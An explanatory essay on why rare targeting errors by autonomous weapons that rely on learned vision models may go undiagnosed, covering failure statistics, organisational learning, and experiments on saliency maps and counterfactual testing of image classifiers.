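# Why rare errors in autonomous weapons may go unexplained

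## What makes an error in an autonomous weapon hard to explain

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines the term in much this way. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon strikes when sensor readings, such as heat, shape or speed, match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know in advance when or where it will strike.

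A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does, and it is usually easy to explain why a mine went off. Errors are harder to explain when a weapon recognises its targets with a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from rules that a person wrote. If such a weapon works well, it seldom errs, so its makers have few errors to learn from and may be unable to find out why one occurred.

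The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a person decides whether to strike. If a strike proposed by such software goes wrong, investigators can ask the analyst who approved it what she saw, what she checked and why she agreed. Investigators have no such witness for an autonomous weapon's strike, because no one approves the target between activation and impact. The officer who activated the weapon can explain why he used it at that place and time, but not why it hit a particular vehicle.

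In practice, human and machine decisions are not always easy to separate. In March 2003 the operator of a US Patriot air-defence battery accepted the computer's mistaken identification of a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the battery shot down the jet, killing its crew. It was the first of two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down during the invasion of Iraq. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts that an Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". An operator who approves a target because they trust the system can add little to the explanation of an error.

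In a hypothetical case, an army launches a drone over farmland behind the enemy's front line. The drone carries a camera, a warhead and a learned model, and its target profile is a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The model labels a tractor pulling irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher, and the drone dives on the tractor and kills the driver.

### Code that people can read and models that they cannot

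If programmers had written the drone's recognition software by hand, investigators could read it. They might find a rule that classifies a vehicle of a certain length with several parallel tubes above the chassis as a launcher. They could run the tractor's measurements through the program line by line, see which conditions the pipes had satisfied, and rewrite the line that caused the error. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) consider this the main advantage of rule-based programs, because the designers set the rules deliberately and so know why the program reached its conclusion.

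Software can fail even when people can read its code. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down. Testing had missed the problem, but people could identify the cause after the failure.

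Investigators may be unable to explain an error made by a learned model. In training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's labels match the correct ones on the example pictures. The result is a long calculation, which in a deep neural network is spread over perhaps thousands of simple units, none of which determines the answer by itself. An investigator can print every number and still not know why the model mislabeled a tractor. Such a model is opaque, meaning that people can observe its output, but those responsible for it cannot see the reasons for it.

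Some models are more opaque than others. Kwik and Van Engers borrow a distinction between strong black boxes, which give no insight, and weak ones, which allow a loose ranking of the variables that mattered. They also point out that even if each model in a weapon is readable, combining several may produce a system whose overall decision nobody can follow.

The model's confidence score is not much of a guide either. Scharre describes an experiment with neural networks that could generally identify objects about as well as people can. When shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. If the drone's log contained the entry "rocket launcher, 97 percent", investigators would learn what the model computed but not why.

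### Four questions about one strike

People who want the tractor strike explained may be asking any of four questions.

1. What happened? The drone hit a tractor, at a certain time and place, and no launcher was there. Wreckage, witnesses and satellite pictures can settle this without any access to the software.
2. Which component failed? The camera may have been out of focus, the model may have mislabelled a sharp picture, or staff may have loaded the wrong target profile.
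3. Why did the model give that output? It may have responded to the parallel pipes, or to the heat of the engine, or to ploughed soil that happened to surround most of the launchers in its training pictures.
4. What change would prevent a recurrence? Candidates include more farm vehicles in the training pictures, a second sensor, or a ban on flying the drone over farmland.

Diagnosing an error means finding its cause well enough to say what change would prevent it from recurring. This does not always require understanding the model's inner workings. A commander can forbid flights over farmland without that understanding, though the restriction may be cruder than necessary. To make a targeted repair, engineers have to know which failure mode (a kind of error with a single underlying cause) they are dealing with. If the model responded to parallel pipes, a lorry carrying scaffolding poles is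 in the same danger as the tractor. If it responded to ploughed soil, the lorry may be safe on a paved road, and training the model on a thousand more pictures of pipes would not fix the error.

Even finding the faulty component can be hard. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that the parts of a complex system are so interconnected that a failure may not reveal which part went wrong. A learned model can also make an error when nothing in it has broken, by performing exactly the calculation its training produced on a sharp image. The enemy may also have contributed to the error. Kwik and Van Engers consider an adversary who disguises himself to evade the weapon and unintentionally contributes to the fatal misclassification of a civilian.

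Some civilian deaths need a different kind of explanation because the weapon did not malfunction. If the drone hits a real launcher and the blast kills a farmer in the next field, the harm is incidental. The law of armed conflict permits it, provided the attacker took feasible precautions and the expected harm was not excessive in relation to the military advantage. If an officer sends the drone against tractors on purpose, his orders explain the attack. Intelligence staff may also wrongly report that enemy troops have taken over a farm and the farmers have fled. If the commander then sets the drone to strike any vehicle in the yard and it hits a tractor, the drone has matched its target profile correctly, and the error was in the report.

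These cases can look alike to someone at the scene, and official categories do not always separate them. The US Defense Department's term "unintended engagement", which Scharre quotes, covers force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law allows. The case of the tractor in the farmyard arguably falls under this term, although fixing the drone would not prevent another such death.

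### How the worry took shape

When Scharre wrote his report at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he could still say that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. He assumed that they would work under most conditions and asked what risk remained, especially whether an operator could predict when the weapon would fail and stop it in time. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that unforeseen failures in a complex, tightly coupled system may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough time. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part passes straight to the next. Scharre added that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every identical weapon, whereas thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make precisely the same mistake.

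UNIDIR applied the same theory in the same year, partly because it was impatient with a diplomatic debate centred on the "responsibility gap", a situation in which a harm seems to call for someone to blame but nobody meets the conditions for blame. It gave more space to learned models. It observed that even the people running a trained network do not fully understand what the network has learned, and it judged the techniques for finding out "crude". It also repeated a warning from the political scientist Scott Sagan that denial of responsibility and faulty reporting cripple an organisation's efforts to learn from accidents.

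Both works are mostly about predicting and preventing accidents. Kwik and Van Engers paid more attention to what happens afterwards and treated explanation as part of a state's legal duty to stop violations from recurring. They concluded that a weapon with no interpretability could not meet the law's requirements. The ICRC now calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently "understand, predict or explain".

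That formula combines abilities that don't always occur together. Thorough testing might let a commander predict that the drone will mislabel one vehicle in ten thousand, even if nobody can explain why it mislabels that vehicle. Scharre had made a similar point, calling it a misunderstanding that complex autonomous systems are simply unpredictable, since they may behave predictably under most conditions and fail at limits that nobody has identified.

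### The argument in four premises

Put together, the worry runs as follows.

1. A weapon that seldom errs gives investigators few errors to study.
2. If the weapon relies on an opaque model, no error comes with a reason that anyone can read.
3. Combat destroys or hides the records that might make up for this.
4. Repairing the weapon and blaming someone for the error both require a known cause.

Therefore a rare error may go unrepaired, and nobody may answer for it.

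Statistically, how much anyone can learn from a few errors depends on what one counts. Two of the Patriot's 11 firings in the Iraq invasion hit friendly aircraft, an appalling rate of 18 percent. Yet a Pentagon task force that Scharre cites estimated that the batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. The unit for counting error rates is the engagement, one occasion on which a weapon could select and strike a target, so the relevant number is nearer to the millions. Armies can also gather more cases without waiting for more deaths, by provoking failures in tests and by recording near misses, events that would have been harmful errors had a person, a safeguard or chance not prevented them.

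Having few cases is not a great obstacle when investigators can understand each one. Investigators traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to faulty O-ring seals and the loss of Columbia, seventeen years later, to falling foam insulation. Engineers could address both of these specific causes in later designs. Rarity is mainly a problem when the system is also opaque, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that a learned model's errors have no reasons investigators can understand. Laboratory experiments can test that claim, for instance by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether a method of explanation finds it. UNIDIR's assessment of such methods is ten years old and cannot settle the question.

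The evidence on what records survive comes from official inquiries and investigations of recent strikes, such as the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The plainest difficulty, which Kwik and Van Engers mention, is that some weapons destroy themselves on impact. If the weapon sent its images to the ground before impact, investigators may still attempt a replay by running the same model version on the recorded inputs. This is harder if the model keeps learning after deployment. By the time of the strike, its parameters may differ from those the army tested and from those in every surviving drone, leaving investigators without the version that erred. Freezing the model before deployment removes this obstacle but, as Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge, makes the weapon somewhat less versatile.

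Repairing a weapon may require less knowledge of an error's cause than assigning blame does. According to Kwik and Van Engers, a user whose weapon malfunctions must find the cause and correct it, or withdraw the weapon if they cannot correct it. Withdrawal requires no diagnosis, and repair may require only a partial one. In April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators identified a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. They also found that the battery was in automatic-fire mode and that its operator had brought it to readiness without realizing it would fire. Why the missile then homed in on the aircraft remained unknown, but according to Scharre the military has since corrected the problems behind both shootdowns, in the equipment and in crew training. Blame is harder to assign when the cause is only partly known, because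 the law seldom punishes people for outcomes they could not have foreseen.

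## What the statistics of rare failures allow us to learn

How much data investigators need depends on what they want to establish. Showing that errors are rare, or that a repair has worked, takes an enormous number of engagements. Finding a cause can take fewer errors than one might expect, if investigators know where to look.

### How many clean engagements support a low error rate

Suppose the drone's makers want to claim that it strikes a wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 10,000. Each tractor it correctly leaves alone also counts as an engagement. If every engagement has the same chance p of an error, and the engagements are independent, the chance of n engagements without an error is (1 − p)^n.

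The testers want the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record. By convention they rule out any p that would have made such a record less than 5 percent likely, so the limit lies where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n engagements without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the drone needs about 30,000 error-free engagements.

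A good weapon can easily fail this test. A drone that errs once in 20,000 engagements is twice as safe as the claim requires, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 engagements without an error. If the testers decide in advance to tolerate one error, they need about 47,000 engagements.

A count of zero errors is also only as reliable as the search for them. Drug researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to consider how thorough the detection methods were. An army that never inspects the wreckage may record a destroyed tractor as a launcher and count the engagement as error-free.

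As the tolerated failure rate falls, the testing needed to verify it becomes impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

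The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock took as their benchmark the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a rate no worse than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires about 96 deaths. An 80 percent chance of proving a 20 percent improvement on human drivers would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet.

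One error in 10,000 is a far looser standard, and testing to it is feasible. It matches a limit in British nuclear guidance, which forbids assessors to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites that limit as one way to avoid unverifiable claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

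A good track record does only a little to reduce the testing a new weapon needs. If a manufacturer's eight previous weapons all met the requirement, and nothing else is known about its methods, a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use puts the chance that the ninth will meet it at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 percent, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it won't.

Adding a second model doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the drone strikes only when two models both report a launcher, and each model errs once in 1,000 engagements. If their errors were independent, both would err together once in a million engagements, but the makers would have to show that independence. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict.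 Some inputs are harder than others, so a tractor that fools one model is more likely than other vehicles to fool the second. The testers therefore have to count joint errors directly and apply the rule of three to those as well.

### Confirming that a repair worked

After the tractor strike, engineers might add pictures of farm machinery to the training set and retrain the model. Retraining can alter numbers throughout the model, so the record from before the repair no longer describes it. If the repair achieved nothing and the drone still errs once in 10,000 engagements on average, it has a 37 percent chance of completing the next 10,000 without an error. After such a run, its makers would probably conclude that the repair had worked. The chance of an error-free run falls to 5 percent only at about 30,000 engagements. Confirming the repair therefore takes as many engagements as supporting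 the original claim did.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. They cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off because each fix becomes as likely to make the software worse as better.

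Even successful repairs bring diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

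Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could skip the long wait by extrapolating from the faults they had already removed. They used an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six successive versions. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

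Knowing the cause of an error greatly reduces the testing needed to check its repair. Suppose one engagement in 1,000 involves a tractor carrying pipes, and the drone strikes one such tractor in ten, for an overall error rate of 1 in 10,000. An engineer who knows that pipes are the problem can test the repaired model on new pictures of tractors carrying pipes. Without a diagnosis, she wouldn't know to use those pictures. If the repair had done nothing, the model would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting about 30 of them right in a row, so she can learn in an afternoon whether the repair worked. She still needs the long run of tests to check for new faults elsewhere.

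### Finding a cause by comparing errors

Investigators who cannot interpret a model's internal workings can still compare its errors. If every object the drone wrongly struck had parallel pipes on it, they would suspect the pipes. They would then have to work out how many errors it takes to make coincidence a poor explanation for what the scenes share.

Suppose investigators list 1,000 features that a scene might have, such as pipes, smoke, wet ground or a low sun. Each is present in 10 percent of ordinary engagements, independently of the others. One feature causes all the errors, so it is present in every one. Each of the other features has a 0.1^k chance of being present in all of the first k errors, so investigators will be unable to rule out about 1,000 × 0.1^k of them. The assumed error rate in the table is 1 in 10,000.

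| Errors compared | Engagements needed, on average | Innocent features present in every error | Chance that only the true cause remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | practically none |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 40,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Four errors will usually be enough to isolate the cause from a list of a thousand features. Each further error eliminates nine-tenths of the remaining candidates, so a list of a million features would need only three more. But at one error per 10,000 engagements, an army with 1,000 engagements a year would need 40 years to collect four errors, and each of them might kill someone.

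The investigators' task is also easier in this example than it would be in practice. If each feature were present in half of all engagements, they would need ten errors, and so 100,000 engagements, to rule out all but one of the features that did not cause the errors. Features of real scenes also tend to occur together. Pipes, irrigation channels and ploughed soil are all found on farms, so investigators could not tell which of them caused the errors, however many errors occurred on similar farms.

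The cause of an error might not be on an investigator's list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes research by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns help a model label ordinary pictures correctly, so training doesn't teach it to ignore them. An investigator who lists only things with names, like pipes and smoke, would never consider them.

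Even a feature that survives the comparison may be only part of the explanation. If pipes are present in 10 percent of engagements, the drone will have encountered them about 1,000 times for each error and nearly always acted correctly. Something else must also have been present when it erred, perhaps a certain camera angle. Investigators can look for it by comparing the errors with successful engagements that involved pipes, but only if the army kept recordings of those successes.

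Rare errors are hardest to explain when they have different causes. Suppose the drone has made ten errors and pipes caused only three of them. The ten errors may have no feature in common, so investigators have to look for features that recur in some of them. By chance alone, about 70 of the 1,000 irrelevant features will be present in at least three of the ten errors. The pipes are then one of roughly 70 possible causes, even though the investigators have more than twice as many errors as they needed when there was a single cause.

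### Estimating how many failure modes remain unseen

Investigators can estimate how much they have yet to discover. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited largely to Alan Turing. A naturalist collecting butterflies wants to know the chance that the next one she catches will belong to a species she hasn't caught before. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species she has caught exactly once, divided by the total number of butterflies she has caught.

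We can see why this works by setting aside each butterfly in turn and checking whether its species is among the rest. The species will be missing only if it was caught once. The share of butterflies whose species is missing is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next butterfly will be of a new species.

The same method applies to errors. If seven of ten errors are each the only known example of their failure mode, there is about a 0.7 probability that the next error will come from a mode nobody has seen. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten errors. Suppose the other three errors share one failure mode, which makes eight known modes. If engineers fixed all eight perfectly, they would prevent only about 30 percent of future errors, and the error rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 14,000.

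If just one of the ten errors were of a kind seen only once, the same work would prevent about 90 percent of future errors. Two weapons with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how much their makers gain from studying past errors.

To use the estimate, an investigator must first decide which errors are of the same kind, which is difficult with an opaque model. She might put a tractor with irrigation pipes and a lorry with scaffolding poles into different categories, even though the model responded to parallel tubes both times. She might also group two tractors together, even though the model responded to the engine's heat in one case and the soil in the other. The probability of 0.7 therefore depends on what caused each error, which she may not know.

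### Organisations with few accidents to learn from

Statisticians treat each error as one entry in a count. Organisations can learn more from an accident than that, but social scientists disagree about how much. Charles Perrow was pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he distinguished accidents in which a component fails from those in which several parts interact in a way that the operators cannot understand, and he considered the second kind inevitable. If he is right, a full explanation of the last accident gives limited protection, because the next may involve a different combination of parts.

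Other researchers studied organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy list what these organisations have in common, including constant training, redundancy, limited use of trial and error, and local staff who can make decisions within a strong shared culture of safety. The researchers they cite also doubt that it matters much in practice whether an accident is inevitable, since the expected accident may not come until long after the system is retired. For example, an army might replace a drone after five years when the expected failure is fifty years away.

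A long clean record can make errors more likely. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedure because nothing bad has happened. After the 30,000 clean engagements that would support a low error rate, officers might stop checking whether a field has farmers in it. The error rate could then rise without any change in the drone, and the record would no longer reflect how the army uses it.

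In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz observed that organisations make up for a lack of events by studying each one in more detail and from more points of view. Organisations also learn from events that nearly happened and from imagined ones. But every near miss is ambiguous, since a pilot who avoids a collision shows both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them.

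They also distinguished between two things an organisation might want from its lessons: agreement on what happened, and an interpretation correct enough to help prevent a recurrence. An inquiry into the tractor strike could easily produce agreement without a correct interpretation. The pipes look like launch tubes to a person, so everyone involved may accept that the pipes misled the model. If the model had in fact responded to the soil, nothing in their discussion of a single opaque error would expose the mistake.

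In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), René Amalberti doubted that the usual methods of learning still work in systems such as commercial aviation, which have less than about one disastrous accident per million events. The accidents that remain often involve no serious breakdown or error. They arise from combinations of small factors, none of which would cause an accident alone, so reports of ordinary incidents do little to predict them. A drone that errs once in 10,000 engagements has a failure rate about a hundred times higher. Many of its errors may still come from simple, recurring faults, so its makers would not be justified in treating them as mysterious.

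### Where the limits give way

The argument from rarity fails when a weapon is used often, because even a low error rate then produces many errors. At one error in 10,000 engagements, an army with 1,000 engagements a year would see an error about once a decade. An army with a million would see about 100 a year, enough for the comparisons above. The larger user learns faster because its weapon makes more errors, and so does more harm in total. Small users could catch up by pooling their records. As Scharre points out, identical weapons share their flaws, so an error in one army's drone is evidence about every drone running the same model.

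Self-driving cars show how much data large-scale use can provide. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. That is about 130 times as many, and more than half of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. The comparison is loose because the calculation assumed no deaths and a constant failure rate, while a company that updates its software accumulates its miles over several versions.

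A large volume of use helps only if someone records it. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies in the United States must report their self-driving cars' crashes but not the miles they drive. The IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, regards this as an obstacle to comparing the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. An army that logs only the drone's strikes would have the same problem, because it also needs to count the vehicles that the drone examined and left alone.

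Changing battlefields weaken the statistics, and collecting more engagements under the same conditions does not fix this. The rule of three works only if engagements are independent and the error rate is constant. Suppose an army records 30,000 engagements without an error, 1,000 in each of 30 districts, but the drone errs only where farmers use a certain type of trailer. The army learns no more about this danger from a thousand engagements in a district without the trailer than from a few. For this failure mode it has 30 observations, and the rule of three supports only the claim that fewer than about one district in ten has the problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An enemy can deliberately create a new environment by changing his vehicles or camouflage.

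These calculations assume that people wait for errors and count them. Engineers with a copy of the model can do more, such as search for rare failures in simulation. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but process them quickly in a test. A drone that meets one possible target a day would need 82 years to complete 30,000 engagements. If its model labels a picture in a tenth of a second, it can process 30,000 pictures in 50 minutes. As Butler and Finelli noted, someone still has to check each answer, and the pictures have to resemble what the drone will meet in the field.

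Preserving the model also makes an error easier to diagnose. In the example with 1,000 features, a single error left about 100 other features as possible causes, and waiting for three more errors took another 30,000 engagements. If the army has kept the model and the picture of the tractor, an investigator can replay the error and alter the scene. She paints out half of the possible causes and runs the model again. If it no longer identifies a launcher, the cause is among the features she removed; otherwise, it is among those that remain. By repeating this with the remaining candidates, she could find the cause in about seven runs.

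That figure is a best case. It holds only if one feature is responsible for the error, the investigator can recognise it, and she can remove it without making the picture so strange that the model errs for a new reason. Whether these conditions hold does not depend on how rarely the drone errs.

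## Experiments on explaining a single error by a learned model

An army that has kept the drone's model and the picture of the tractor can reproduce the error, but it still needs a method for finding the cause and some evidence that the method works. Nobody knows the true cause of a real error, so a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a correct one. Researchers therefore test these methods on models in which they have planted a known cause.

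Military interest in these methods predates most tests of them. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of a programme to make AI systems justify their decisions. Salmanowitz (2018) wrote in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that if the programme succeeded, people could trace responsibility for an unlawful strike to whoever had delegated the task to the weapon. Later experiments have undermined the most popular kind of explanation and given more support to some simpler kinds.

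### Highlighting the pixels that mattered

Feature attribution gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient: a program calculates how much the "launcher" score would change if one pixel of the tractor picture became slightly brighter, does the same for every pixel, and displays the results as a heat map. A more elaborate version, integrated gradients, starts from a reference picture, usually a black one, and turns it into the tractor picture in small steps. Pixel i receives the score

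(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the tractor picture, b is the black one, S is the launcher score and α runs from 0 to 1 as the first picture turns into the second. In words, the program averages the pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change. If the pipes glow on the resulting map, an investigator will probably conclude that the model took them for launch tubes.

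In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether that kind of conclusion is safe. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs but only 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the answer. In the second, half of each had the watermark, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version used the clue. Given one dog and one cat, they ranked the dog as more dog-like 92 percent of the time, but only 79 percent of the time when the watermarks were spread evenly.

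The team then applied five attribution methods to all the networks. When a picture had a watermark, the pixels under it received about twice the average importance. This happened whether the network had learned to use the watermark, had learned that it was irrelevant, or had been trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or irrelevant in training explained 2 to 3 percent. An edge-detection filter, which involves no model, produced similar maps.

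The pipes on the tractor are long, bright and sharp-edged. A heat map would probably highlight them even if the model had responded to the soil, so it would add very little to the investigator's first guess. The finding applies fairly directly to the drone because Clark and colleagues worked with image classifiers, but they left out some popular methods, including Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions rather than single pixels.

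In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until it had lost everything it had learned. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, still produced almost the same heat maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so those methods passed the test. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers, and a viewer could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

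Later work made both passing and failing this test less conclusive. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that researchers could modify a failing method until it passed. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the outcome depends on the data, so nobody should compare methods by this test alone. The watermark experiment is a more demanding test because it compares working networks that learned different things. An investigator's task is closer to telling such networks apart than to telling a trained network from a ruined one.

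### When the investigator does not know what to look for

An explanation method may find a planted cue when the researcher knows where it is, yet be useless to someone who doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished these two cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and planted one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on a cue only if adding it to a picture changed the model's answer to the class paired with that cue more than 85 percent of the time.

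Heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the researchers used pictures containing them, but they also tended to do so when the model did not rely on those cues. The blur was hard to detect even for researchers who knew about it, and pictures without the cue gave no clear sign that the model was faulty.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had not been told about possible cues, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3, the midpoint of the scale, with one. Among those who had been told, only the group using TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has chosen beforehand.

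*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may work for unknown cues after all, and proposed a common measure for comparing them. The disagreement matters a little less for the tractor than for a routine safety check, because investigators have the picture that triggered the error, and whatever the model responded to is probably in it. They can still overlook something like the blur, and they still face the false alarms.

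A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) explains part of the trouble. It covers methods that satisfy two conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the features' scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for this picture and its average output for the reference pictures. Linearity requires that, if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, satisfy both conditions.

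Suppose an investigator uses such scores to decide whether a small change to the pipes would affect the launcher score. Sensitivity is the chance that she detects an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance that she correctly reports none when there isn't, each taken for the least favourable model. For any reasonably flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

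specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. The scores alone therefore don't guarantee better performance than chance.

A feature can have the same attribution in two models that respond differently to a small change in it. Suppose the only feature is the brightness of the pipes, and the launcher score is 0.1 for black pipes and 0.9 for pipes as bright as those in the picture. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.8, the difference between the two scores. But one model's score may reach 0.9 at half the picture's brightness and stay there, while another's is still rising steeply at the picture's brightness. Dimming the pipes slightly would then change only the second model's score.

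This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on networks trained on standard data. On images, integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients and two other local methods did about as well as random guessing. But the experiment treated every pixel as a separate feature, so it is weaker evidence against methods that score whole objects. Bilodeau and colleagues suggested deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it many times.

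### Changing the picture and running the model again

For the tractor, this means replaying the recorded picture with part of it altered, as in the seven-run search for the cause. Researchers call such altered pictures counterfactual inputs. An investigator who suspects the pipes compares the launcher scores with and without them. She also removes something of the same size that should not matter, such as a stretch of hedge. If the score falls from 0.97 to 0.10 without the pipes but only to 0.95 without the hedge, she can conclude, without interpreting anything inside the model, that the pipes affected this output.

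The main difficulty is thinking of the right edits. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used a program built on a language model to do this. The program proposes what an image model might be relying on, edits or generates pictures to test the idea, and revises it based on the results. It then checks its conclusion on new pictures, some with the suspected attribute and some without. If the scores for the two groups do not differ as expected, it starts another round.

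To test the program, the team built 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of planted dependence, such as on an object's colour or background. Each model combined an ordinary object detector with a second detector for the planted attribute, and lowered its score when the attribute was missing. The program did better with repeated checking, and usually stopped after two to four rounds. In one case it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The fresh pictures did not support this, because the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with.

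Li and colleagues also examined models without planted dependences and found that YOLOv8, a detector they describe as trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is unusually relevant evidence that a vision model's hidden dependences can be discovered, because a drone could carry a similar model. The tests with planted dependences were easier than real cases in one respect, because every dependence was a single attribute with a name. A program that forms its hypotheses in words is poorly suited to finding the patterns without names that Ilyas and colleagues described.

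An investigator may not need the manufacturer's cooperation. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that looks for misleading cues in a vision model using only its output probabilities, without access to its training data or internals. The program generates pictures from a written description and repeatedly revises the description to raise the probability of a chosen label. For "rocket launcher", the description might shift towards parallel tubes or ploughed fields. Either would be a possible explanation, but the investigator would still have to show that the same cue misled the model in the tractor picture.

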